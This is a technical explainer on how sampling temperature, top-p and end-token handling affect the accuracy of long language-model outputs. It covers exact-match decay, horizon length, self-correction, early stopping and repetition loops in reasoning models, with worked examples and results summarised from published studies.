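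A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the effect of temperature depends on how the model divides the remaining 1% among the wrong ones. If one wrong token has all of it, the chance of an error at T = 1.5 is 4.5%. If 1,000 wrong tokens share it equally, the chance is 32%, because a higher temperature raises the probability of each one. The two-token formula can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of an error at temperatures above 1.

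Top-p sampling can remove the effect. With p = 0.9 and a correct token at 99%, the method keeps only that token, so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding at any length. Sampling is random only at steps where the top token has a probability below p. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection depends on whether the temperature is applied before or after the tokens are selected. Three widely used programs, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang, apply the temperature first. In long texts from ten models, top-p with p = 0.9 typically kept two tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. By default, llama.cpp selects the tokens first, so the temperature can't add new ones. Two tests that both report "T = 1.5, top-p 0.9" may therefore have sampled in very different ways.

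### When the margin shrinks with length

So far the model has been equally sure of its tokens at every length. On sequences longer than those in training, the margin will often shrink as well. With two tokens and a margin of m,

γ_T = 1 / (1 + exp(m / T))

Suppose the margin at every step is 8 for a 20-token answer, 6 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 500-token answer. The table gives exact match for each.

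| Answer length | Margin | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 6 | 78.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.01% | 19.3% | 84.6% | 100% |

Greedy decoding would show perfect length generalisation here because every margin is still positive, while sampling at T = 1 would show a collapse. Sampling can therefore show a decline well before greedy decoding does.

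The sampled score alone doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the model. If the margin had stayed at 8, exact match at T = 1 would still have fallen to 84.6% at 500 tokens, because longer outputs require more draws. The further drop to 0.01% comes from the smaller margin.

However, when an answer has one hard step and the model is certain of the rest, sampling can lose less accuracy with length than greedy decoding and score higher on the longer problems. If the margin at the hard step falls from 1 to −1 as the problems get longer, greedy accuracy drops from 100% to zero, while accuracy at T = 1 drops from 73% to 27%.

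Roush and colleagues found direct signs of shrinking margins. They hid 16 key-value pairs in novels of between 8,000 and one million tokens and asked models for each value. With greedy decoding, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 nats at the shortest length to 0.37 at the longest. (Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is 0 if one token has all the probability.) If only two tokens were possible, the less likely one would have a probability of about 0.3% at the shortest length and 12% at the longest, giving margins of 5.8 and 2.0. The real distributions have more tokens, and the top one isn't always correct, so these figures are only a rough guide.

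At T = 1, the choice of sampling method made little difference at any length. At T = 1.5, results with unrestricted sampling and top-p were worse, and the drop grew as the novels got longer. At one million tokens, the model found 48% of the values with unrestricted sampling and 59% with top-p. It found 75%, about as many as at T = 1, with a stricter rule called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the top score. The answers were short at every length, so the larger drop on longer novels can't be explained by bad draws adding up over a long output. Roush and colleagues attribute it to the model becoming less certain as the text gets longer.

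### Exact match at every temperature from one pass

For tasks with one right answer, there is no need to sample at all. A gold-prefix pass gives the scores of all tokens at every step of the correct answer. Dividing the scores by T and applying the softmax gives the probability of each correct token at that temperature, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that sampling would produce the whole answer. Averaging over test items gives

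expected exact match at T = average over items of Π_t p_T(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where x is the input and y_1 … y_n is the correct answer, ending in the end token. As with greedy exact match, the gold prefix doesn't distort the result, because a correct output matches it at every step.

For example, suppose the correct answer is "8", "2" and the end token, the margins are 5, 1 and 4, and there is one rival token at each step. The same three margins give every row of this table:

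| Temperature | "8" | "2" | End token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.507 |

Most of the risk comes from the "2", which a single exact-match score would not reveal.

This method also measures probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. If exact match is 0.01%, sampling would take about 10,000 draws on average to produce one success, while this method computes the value directly. It removes sampling noise, but not the error from having a limited number of test items. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, keeps very small products from being rounded to zero.

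At T = 1, the probability of sampling a particular answer of n tokens is the product of its token probabilities, which equals 1 / perplexity^n. A perplexity of 1.01 looks almost perfect, but at that perplexity the chance of sampling the correct answer is 37% if it has 100 tokens and 0.005% if it has 1,000.

The same pass can cover top-p and similar methods if the program applies their rules to the scores at each step. If a rule removes the correct token at any step, the chance of generating the correct answer for that item is zero. Like the greedy shortcut, this estimate doesn't work for tasks with several acceptable answers or for tests that score only the final answer, and it can't give free-running token accuracy.

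### Experiments on temperature and longer tasks

*The Communication Bottleneck* provides the strongest published sign that temperature and length interact outside retrieval. In its tests, a model turns an arithmetic expression into a short word problem without mathematical symbols, and a model then tries to recover the expression from the words. The temperature sweep used Phi-4 with five seeds at each setting. Accuracy on expressions with five levels of nesting fell from 34.6% at T = 0 to 12.7% at T = 1, but accuracy on expressions with two levels stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature.

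The contrast between depths two and five is uncertain because the test had 830 expressions at depth five but only 15 at depth two. Each depth-two expression is worth nearly 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate decline at that depth. Depth also doesn't measure output length. The prompt asked for two or three sentences however complicated the expression was, so the extra damage at depth five probably comes from harder word choices rather than from sampling many more tokens.

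Some of the drop in overall accuracy also came from word problems that scored zero because they failed an automatic rule check, mainly for mathematical symbols. The share that passed fell from 89.6% to 70.5%. That change alone would have lowered overall accuracy from 35.7% to about 28%, but it fell to 13.9%, so most of the loss came from word problems that passed the check.

In a test of repeated programming tasks, however, sampling errors did not seem to accumulate from round to round. In *EvaLooop*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a model write a program from a description, describe the program in words, write a new program from those words, and so on for ten rounds or until a program failed its tests. Over 13 models and five runs, the average was 6.38 successful rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. If sampling errors had accumulated, the sampled runs should have ended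 earlier.

However, the average hides differences between models. Fang, Ding and colleagues separately compared greedy decoding, their standard setting, with temperatures of 0.2 to 0.8, using a score that gives extra weight to long runs of success. At 0.8, the seven models with the highest greedy scores lost about 1% of their average score, and the other six lost 16%. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, fell from 2.640 to 1.246. The ranking of the 13 models hardly changed, although decoding can reverse the order of two models in other tests. Stronger models probably lose less because they have larger margins, so a moderate temperature rarely changes an important token. Any program that passes the tests also counts as correct, so many of the changes that sampling does make are harmless.

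Repeated translation shows a clearer effect of temperature over many rounds. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translate 30 news articles from English to French and back. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At T = 1 it kept falling. One simple explanation for the levelling off is that greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so if an article comes back unchanged from one round trip, it will come back unchanged from all later ones. Sampling makes new draws in every round, so the text can always change again.

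In open-ended writing, low temperatures can do more harm than high ones, because models often fall into repetitive loops at low temperatures. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated as generated text got longer, but less so with random decoding methods than with deterministic ones. The formula (1 − γ)^N doesn't apply to open-ended writing, since differing from the reference text is not a mistake.

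### Does the risk stay the same at every step?

The risk varies widely between tokens. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 school mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved with greedy decoding. At points where the model was about to write a whole number, they replaced the greedy token with a sampled one and measured how often the final answer was wrong. At some points it was nearly always wrong, and these tended to be where the model was uncertain. In one problem about sports clothing, the correct price for a pair of shoes was 20. When the model began that number with 30 instead, its final answer was 105 rather than 115.

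Spreading the risk of error unevenly across an answer's tokens barely changes its chance of being right if the total risk stays the same. A 100-token answer with a 1% risk at every token has a 36.6% chance of being right. If 10 of the tokens carry a 10% risk and the others carry none, the chance is 34.9%. The effect of length depends on how the number of risky tokens grows as answers get longer.

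Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) build on this point in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They object to the popular argument that a language model's errors must multiply until long outputs are almost certainly wrong, and propose that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, which are those that depend on distant context or general knowledge. Their error rate is e_key, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the remaining tokens. Suppose e_key is 10%, e_non is zero, and a 100-token text has 10 key tokens. The text then has a 35% chance of being correct. At 400 tokens, the chance is 1.5% if k grows in proportion to length, 12% if k grows with the square root of length, and still 35% if k stays at 10.

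Arbuzov and colleagues argue that k grows more slowly than length, but they draw this from a synthesis of other work and haven't fitted the model to data. The claim is plausible for prose, where grammar and earlier sentences settle many of the words. It doesn't apply to copying random digits, where every digit is a key token, and adding long random numbers is similar. Exponential decay is therefore the right baseline for the tasks in most length tests on small models.

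Variation in risk between test items makes a larger difference. If half the items have no risk and the other half have a 2% risk per token, the average risk is still 1%, but expected exact match at 500 tokens is 50%, whereas a uniform 1% risk would give 0.7%. A curve that flattens out as answers get longer may therefore only mean that the easy items are still succeeding. The one-pass estimate avoids this problem because it multiplies the probabilities within each item before averaging across items.

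### Horizon length and the running-sum test

The decay formula also gives the length at which a model reaches a chosen success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For s = 0.5, the horizon is 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Near perfect accuracy, a gain of less than one point per step can make the horizon ten times as long. Two assumptions lie behind the formula: that p is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that a model never corrects a mistake.

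If the errors come from sampling, the horizon depends heavily on temperature and is infinite with greedy decoding. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.01 and two possible tokens, the horizon is 69 tokens at T = 1, about 490 at T = 0.7 and about 6,800 at T = 0.5.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a running sum. The prompt gives the model a dictionary in which 100 common five-letter words each have a value from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to the total and reports the new total. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in half of the trials. The models made few errors when looking up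 values and adding numbers were separate tasks, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

Most of these runs used temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, and the trends were the same at T = 0. Greedy decoding at T = 0 removes unlucky draws, so they can't be the main cause of the decline. The models must often have ranked a wrong token first. Sinha and colleagues also sampled several answers per turn from a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and took the most common one. Accuracy improved only slightly, although voting should remove most unlucky draws because different samples rarely make the same random mistake.

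This result doesn't show that temperature is harmless on long tasks, because the runs also used top-p sampling, with p = 0.8 for Qwen without reasoning and p = 0.95 for Gemma. If the software applied the temperature first, and only two tokens were possible, the Qwen models would always have picked the top token when its original probability was above 73%, and Gemma when it was above 85%. The comparison was therefore between greedy decoding and something close to it. Unrestricted sampling at T = 1 might have changed the results far more.

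Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as the task went on. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new value correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the longer context caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

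Self-conditioning can't lower exact match, however. The first mistake already makes the answer wrong, and before it the output contains no mistakes for the model to copy. The same is true of horizon length, which Sinha and colleagues define as the number of steps without any mistake. Suppose γ is 0.01 until the first error and 0.1 afterwards. Exact match at 100 steps is 36.6% with or without self-conditioning, but self-conditioning lowers accuracy at step 100 from 99% to 93%. The effect therefore matters for token accuracy and other scores that give credit after a mistake. A higher temperature lowers these scores in two ways, by causing the first mistake sooner and by leaving more errors in the text that follows.

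Two later papers narrow the finding. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter that only rises by 1 at each step, even where the running sum fails, so the decline depends on what each step requires. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from edited histories with no outside environment. That evidence therefore can't separate the effect of reading about a mistake from the effect of the mistake itself, such as a file that stays changed.

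Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors in Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained to reason this way with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, and that the model may have approached each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning was removed from the history. Asking the Gemma models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

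Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters, could add at most about six values in one turn with 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the horizon formula with s = 0.8, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 10,000 steps.

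### What self-correction changes

Under exact token matching, a single wrong token makes the whole output count as wrong, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes. A model therefore can't recover from an error by correcting itself later.

When only the final result counts, a model can recover. Suppose it is keeping track of some quantity, such as a running total. At each step, a correct value becomes wrong with probability γ, and a wrong value becomes correct again with probability r. The chance that the value is correct after N steps is

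P = r / (r + γ) + [γ / (r + γ)] × (1 − γ − r)^N

With r = 0, this is (1 − γ)^N, which falls to zero as N grows. For any other r, accuracy levels off at r / (r + γ). The table shows this for γ = 0.01.

| Chance of correction per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

If r is greater than γ, accuracy never falls to 50%, so the horizon for s = 0.5 is infinite. The middle row also describes parity, where a second error cancels the first by accident and 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Sinha and colleagues used values from −99 to 99 partly to make such cancellations rare.

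Deliberate correction is less reliable than a fixed r implies, because models can also make mistakes when checking. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. In the early turns, this helped Gemma models that reasoned step by step, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

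Programming agents can correct their mistakes better because they can run their code and see what fails. Roush and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, 50 real software problems and up to 500 steps for each. At T = 1, the model solved 46% with unrestricted sampling and 52% under the strict top-nσ rule, a difference well within chance. These sessions run to tens of thousands of tokens. Even with an error rate of only 0.1% per token, a 20,000-token session would be flawless about twice in a billion attempts, so most sampled departures from the top token must have been harmless or repairable. At T = 1.5, the model solved none of the problems with unrestricted sampling but still solved 52% with top-nσ. The agent could still run its code and see what failed, but unrestricted sampling now produced garbled commands faster than the agent could recover from them.

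## Deciding where the output ends

A model scores zero on exact match for a long answer if it stops one token too early or continues one token too long, even if the rest of the answer is correct. Exact match therefore tests both the ability to produce the right content and the ability to stop in the right place. Greedy decoding makes it possible to measure these two abilities separately.

### Separating content from stopping

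*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) uses an end margin to describe the decision to stop. This margin is the end token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Under greedy decoding, the model stops at the first step where the margin is positive. A researcher can see what the model would have written next by setting the end token's probability to zero.

Blocking the end token doesn't change the ranking of the other tokens, so the blocked output matches the normal one until the normal one stops. Cutting the blocked output at the first positive end margin produces the normal output, so a single blocked run gives both. The table shows four imaginary models copying 7 2 9 4 0 8.

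| Blocked output | End margin first positive | Normal output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 9 4 0 8 … | after 6 digits | 7 2 9 4 0 8 | 1 |
| 7 2 9 4 0 8 … | after 4 digits | 7 2 9 4 | 0 |
| 7 2 9 4 4 4 … | after 4 digits | 7 2 9 4 | 0 |
| 7 2 9 4 0 8 8 8 … | after 8 digits | 7 2 9 4 0 8 8 8 | 0 |

The second and third models give the same normal output, but only the second could have finished the copy.

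Newman and colleagues use the term length oracle for an evaluation that chooses the best place to end the output. For a single network and a task with one right answer, the oracle score and the normal score are related:

normal exact match = oracle exact match × share of those correct items on which the model also stops in the right place

If the content is right on 95% of items and the model stops correctly on a fifth of those, the normal score is 19%.

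When a model stops can also distort comparisons outside length tests. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) studied image-captioning models whose extra training had made them mention fewer objects that weren't in the picture. Adding a constant to the end token's score made the original model stop earlier. When the original model mentioned as many real objects as the retrained models did, early stopping alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement for three of the four models.

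### How a model learns a stopping position

Suppose a model is trained to copy strings of 1 to 10 digits, with every length equally common. Of the training outputs that reach k digits, 1/(11 − k) end there, which is 10% after one digit, 50% after nine and 100% after ten. The data therefore fit the rule "stop when the whole input is copied" and the rule "stop when the whole input is copied or after ten digits, whichever comes first" equally well, but only the first rule works on longer strings.

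Some networks do learn to stop according to the input. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) trained an LSTM with just four units to copy strings of up to nine a's and b's. The value of one unit fell by about 1 for each letter the network read and rose by about 1 for each letter it wrote. When the value returned to zero, the network wrote the end token. On strings of up to 14 letters, the network sometimes confused an a with a b but never got the length wrong. But it copied a string of 28 b's as 27, because the steps were not exactly 1 and the small differences added up.

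Dräger's experiments show that a network can control when it stops separately from what content it produces. The networks had to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. In small recurrent networks, the hidden state carried the number of steps remaining. Dräger altered that state at the boundary between two copies so that it resembled a state with one fewer copy to go. In new sequences, this made 99.5% of outputs end one copy earlier, and 99.4% of content tokens were still correct. A different change to simple state-space models cut the share of outputs that stopped correctly to below 5%, while at least 99.9% of content tokens remained correct.

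### Training without end tokens

Earlier researchers had blocked the end token at test time. Newman and colleagues went further and removed it from the training data, to find out whether learning to predict the end makes a model worse at producing the content. They compared models trained with and without end tokens on brackets, SCAN and translation.

The bracket test described earlier used strings about ten times as long as those in training but nested no deeper. The strings had two types of bracket. Wherever a bracket could close, a model had to give the correct type more than 80% of the total probability it gave to closing brackets. The table shows the median of five runs.

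| Maximum depth | Training length | Test length | With end tokens | Without end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

All the models had perfect scores at the training lengths. The models don't decide when to stop in this test, so early stopping can't explain the lower scores in the fourth column. Training with end tokens made the models worse at choosing brackets on long strings.

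To find out why, Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTMs' hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed clusters, one for each combination of open brackets. In models trained with end tokens, each cluster was stretched out, and the state moved from one side of it to the other as the string went on. Newman and colleagues call these clusters length manifolds. On longer strings, the states bunched up at the tips of the clusters or left them altogether, and the model no longer moved reliably from one cluster to the next. This is probably because a model has to track its position to predict the end token, and positions beyond the training lengths lead to unfamiliar states.

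Models without end tokens still showed this pattern, but less strongly. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets were more common near the end and were a clue to the string's length. When the researchers also removed a random number of tokens from the end of each training string, the scores at all three depths rose to 1.0.

On SCAN, the models used greedy decoding. The cutoff is the length of the longest training output, which is 22 actions in the original split. The last two columns use a length oracle.

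| Cutoff | Model | Normal | End token blocked | Trained without end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | LSTM | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 22 | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 26 | LSTM | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 26 | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 40 | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 40 | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At the original cutoff, both architectures score poorly under normal scoring, with the LSTM slightly ahead. The transformer could produce the right actions for about half of the commands, but it stopped in the wrong place on practically all of them. At a cutoff of 40, nearly all of its errors come from stopping in the wrong place.

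Blocking the end token hardly helped the LSTM at a cutoff of 22, because its longer outputs contained wrong actions. For "look around left thrice", which takes 24 actions, it got the first 16 right and then wrote a mixture of "look" and "jump". The LSTM trained without end tokens got all 24 right.

The hidden states again suggest a cause. In the LSTM trained with end tokens, the state stayed in one cluster once the end token became the most probable. Newman and colleagues call this cluster a length attractor. Forcing the model to continue doesn't move the state out of the cluster, so the model tends to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. In one 48-action example, the state reached the attractor only at position 33, well past the training limit of 22, so the network could process some longer sequences before its state entered the attractor.

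The translation results were inconclusive. The models learned to translate German into English from sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and then translated longer ones. The score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With a length oracle, models trained without end tokens scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than models trained with them. Newman and colleagues had removed the final punctuation, but they suspect that real sentences contain other clues about length.

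Blocking the end token and using an oracle to choose the output length with the highest BLEU raised scores on long sentences by 2.9 to 5.2 points over normal stopping. The same method also raised scores at the training lengths by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so part of the gain comes from choosing the best of several scores.

### What a length oracle can show

A length oracle tests whether a model would produce the right content if something else decided when to stop. A high score with the end token blocked shows that the trained network can produce that content. If the same model scores low when it decides for itself when to stop, the researcher should work on stopping rather than on how the network computes the answer.

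A low score is weaker evidence. At a cutoff of 22, the LSTM with a blocked end token scored 0.18, but the same architecture scored 0.61 when trained without end tokens, so the 0.18 doesn't show what the architecture can learn. The 0.61 came from a network with different weights, so it can't show that the first network had the right content and merely stopped too soon.

The oracle can also lead to a model getting credit for work it didn't do. In one of Kuo and colleagues' tasks, the model lists the distinct symbols in a sequence, so that a b a c b becomes a b c. A model that writes a b c and then keeps adding symbols hasn't correctly determined where the list ends, but a length oracle would cut the output after the c, and the answer would be marked correct. The oracle provides much less information in copying, because the input already determines the output length.

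A deployed model has to stop without access to the right answer, and Newman and colleagues say that a model trained without end tokens is "not usable by itself". For copying, an ordinary program could count the input tokens and stop the model after the same number. The model and program together would be a complete working system that could be scored without an oracle. Translation has no such simple rule for when to stop.

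Newman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a bracket string could end at a given point. For models without end tokens, it was 92% to 100% accurate on the longer strings. This is promising, but a bracket string can end at many points, and the classifier doesn't determine which one to use.

### Later evidence on early stopping

The transformer's failure on SCAN depended heavily on how it represented position. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, trained transformers with end tokens and let them stop normally, but replaced absolute positions with the distances between tokens. The table gives the median exact match over five runs.

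| Cutoff | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 27 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

End tokens in the training data therefore don't prevent length generalisation. A transformer with absolute positions can easily learn to stop at a particular position, and relative positions make that harder. Scores are low at the shortest cutoffs probably because the training data lacks some command templates, as Csordás and colleagues also suggest.

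Absolute positions can't be the whole explanation, however. The models that Lee and colleagues retrained on their own answers had no positional encoding, yet these models' wrong answers to longer problems were still often too short. In ordinary addition, the models started with problems of up to 10 digits, and accuracy collapsed after a few rounds of retraining. When the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. Some short answers came instead from mistakes in content. In multiplication, the models often left out whole steps of the working, so an output's length alone doesn't show which kind of error the model made.

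Comparing the output with the beginning of the correct answer helps show whether a model made errors or only stopped too early. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on strings of 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters, all a's and b's. The models had to copy the string, flip it (swap the a's and b's) or reverse it. They failed at all three tasks as soon as the strings were longer than in training. In copying and flipping, the outputs were mostly correct but ended too early. In reversal, even the beginning was wrong.

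Zavoral and colleagues' conclusion that the copying and flipping models "do not hallucinate, but are unwilling" goes further than the evidence. A model that copies 40 letters correctly and then stops might still have got the 41st wrong. Newman and colleagues' LSTM, for example, began long outputs correctly but then made mistakes. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end token to see whether the models would continue correctly, but they did not test this.

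A second version of each task tested whether the end token itself was the problem. It added filler letters after the answer so that every training output had 70 tokens and the end token always came at the same place. The models still stopped copying too early and switched to the filler. They had learned how long the answer usually was, regardless of which symbol came after it.

### Early stopping in larger models

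Large language models also learn typical output lengths from their training data. *LongWriter* (2024) reports that the models it tested wrote at most about 2,000 words, even when the prompt asked for more. In a controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model, on datasets with different maximum answer lengths. The model's maximum output length rose with the maximum answer length in the fine-tuning data.

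He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for documents with up to 500 chapters. In a task that required 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Developers may train assistants to keep replies short, in which case a short reply isn't a failure of length generalisation. He and colleagues then changed token scores during decoding, without retraining, and raised the average output length of their base model by 148%.

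Masked diffusion models, which fill in a block of blank positions, can have the same problem. Their training data usually pads short answers with end tokens up to the size of the block. *VoidPadding* (2026) compared a model's initial confidence in the end token at each position with the share of padded training answers that had an end token there. The two almost matched, which shows that the model had learned how long answers usually are and was using this to predict the end before it wrote any content. When the researchers blocked the end token in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, it could still generate answers in blocks of 512 tokens.

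### Outputs that never end

A model can also fail to stop. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that greedy decoding can run forever even with a model they call consistent, meaning one that gives infinitely long outputs a total probability of zero.

A model is consistent if its hidden state stays within fixed limits, as it does in most common architectures. The token scores then also stay within limits, so the end token's probability never falls below some positive number ξ. Under unrestricted sampling, the chance that the output has not ended after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. With ξ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.005% after 10,000 steps.

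Greedy decoding gives the end token no such chance unless it ranks first. Welleck and colleagues built a recurrent network in which the end token never reaches the top:

1. One part of the hidden state starts with positive values. The network updates it with positive weights and the tanh function, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.
2. The output weights on this part are positive for every ordinary token and negative for the end token.
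3. A second part of the state records which tokens have occurred, so that each prediction depends on the whole text so far.
4. Ordinary tokens therefore always have positive scores and the end token always has a negative one. The end token ranks last at every step, but its probability never falls below a fixed positive value.

Suppose there are two ordinary tokens, each with a score of 1, and the end token has a score of −1. The end token's probability is then 6.3% at every step. Unrestricted sampling stops after about 16 tokens on average, while greedy decoding never stops. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 never stops either, because the two ordinary tokens hold 93.7% of the probability, which is enough to exclude the end token at every step. The theorem covers any decoding method that always excludes at least the lowest-ranked token.

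The theorem proves only that such networks exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models. Each model continued the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences, and they counted the outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, 12.4% of outputs from a simple recurrent network and 1.5% from an LSTM reached this limit. With unrestricted sampling, none did. GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, was tested with a limit of 500 tokens and reached it in 37.9% of cases with greedy decoding. Reaching a limit doesn't prove that an output would never end, but many of these outputs were repeating the same few words.

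For top-p and similar methods, one solution is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t after t steps, where ε is a small constant. Greedy decoding has to stop once this probability passes one half, which takes at most 693 steps with ε = 0.001. With this change, no output of either recurrent model reached 1,500 tokens, but perplexity rose from 186 to 192 for the simple network and from 178 to 186 for the LSTM. In a length test, the change would also prevent greedy decoding from producing a correct answer much longer than 693 tokens.

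A model that used to stop correctly can lose the ability in later training. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied a form of distillation in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model, which has had more training, scores each token. The students often reached the right answer early and then repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. In the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, student and teacher preferred different end tokens. The training signal for each token the student writes is

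signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different end token 0.9. The training signal for the student's end token is log(0.001/0.8) = −6.7, so the student learns not to stop, although the teacher would have stopped too. The student almost never samples the teacher's end token, so it can't learn to use it. In the Qwen3 experiment, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero.

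Setting the decoding program to accept either end token didn't help, because the student rarely produced the second one and the training signal stayed the same. Adding the two tokens' probabilities together during training largely fixed the problem. In the example, the signal becomes log(0.901/0.8) = +0.12, which slightly encourages stopping. In one experiment, with a model called K2-Horizon, length increased a second time late in training, which differing end tokens could not explain.

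## Reasoning models: repetition loops and output limits

Outputs that never end are most harmful in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. If the model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit, it gives no answer and scores zero on that problem. Greedy decoding makes this more likely. It works well when a small model is copying or adding, because each step has only one correct token. Long reasoning usually has many acceptable next steps, and the most probable one may be to repeat an earlier step.

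Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to restating its last step and 14% to each of five ways of moving on. Greedy decoding restates the step, even though the total probability of moving on is 70%. If the probabilities stay the same, it will restate the step forever. Sampling at T = 1 would restate it ten times in a row only about six times in a million.

Some developers therefore warn users against greedy decoding. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the thinking mode of its Qwen3 models, and tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" because it can cause worse performance and endless repetitions.

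### How often reasoning models loop

The most detailed measurements are in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025). They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as a loop if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A ten-token sentence repeated without a break meets this criterion after 220 tokens.

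All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. These are the rates with greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
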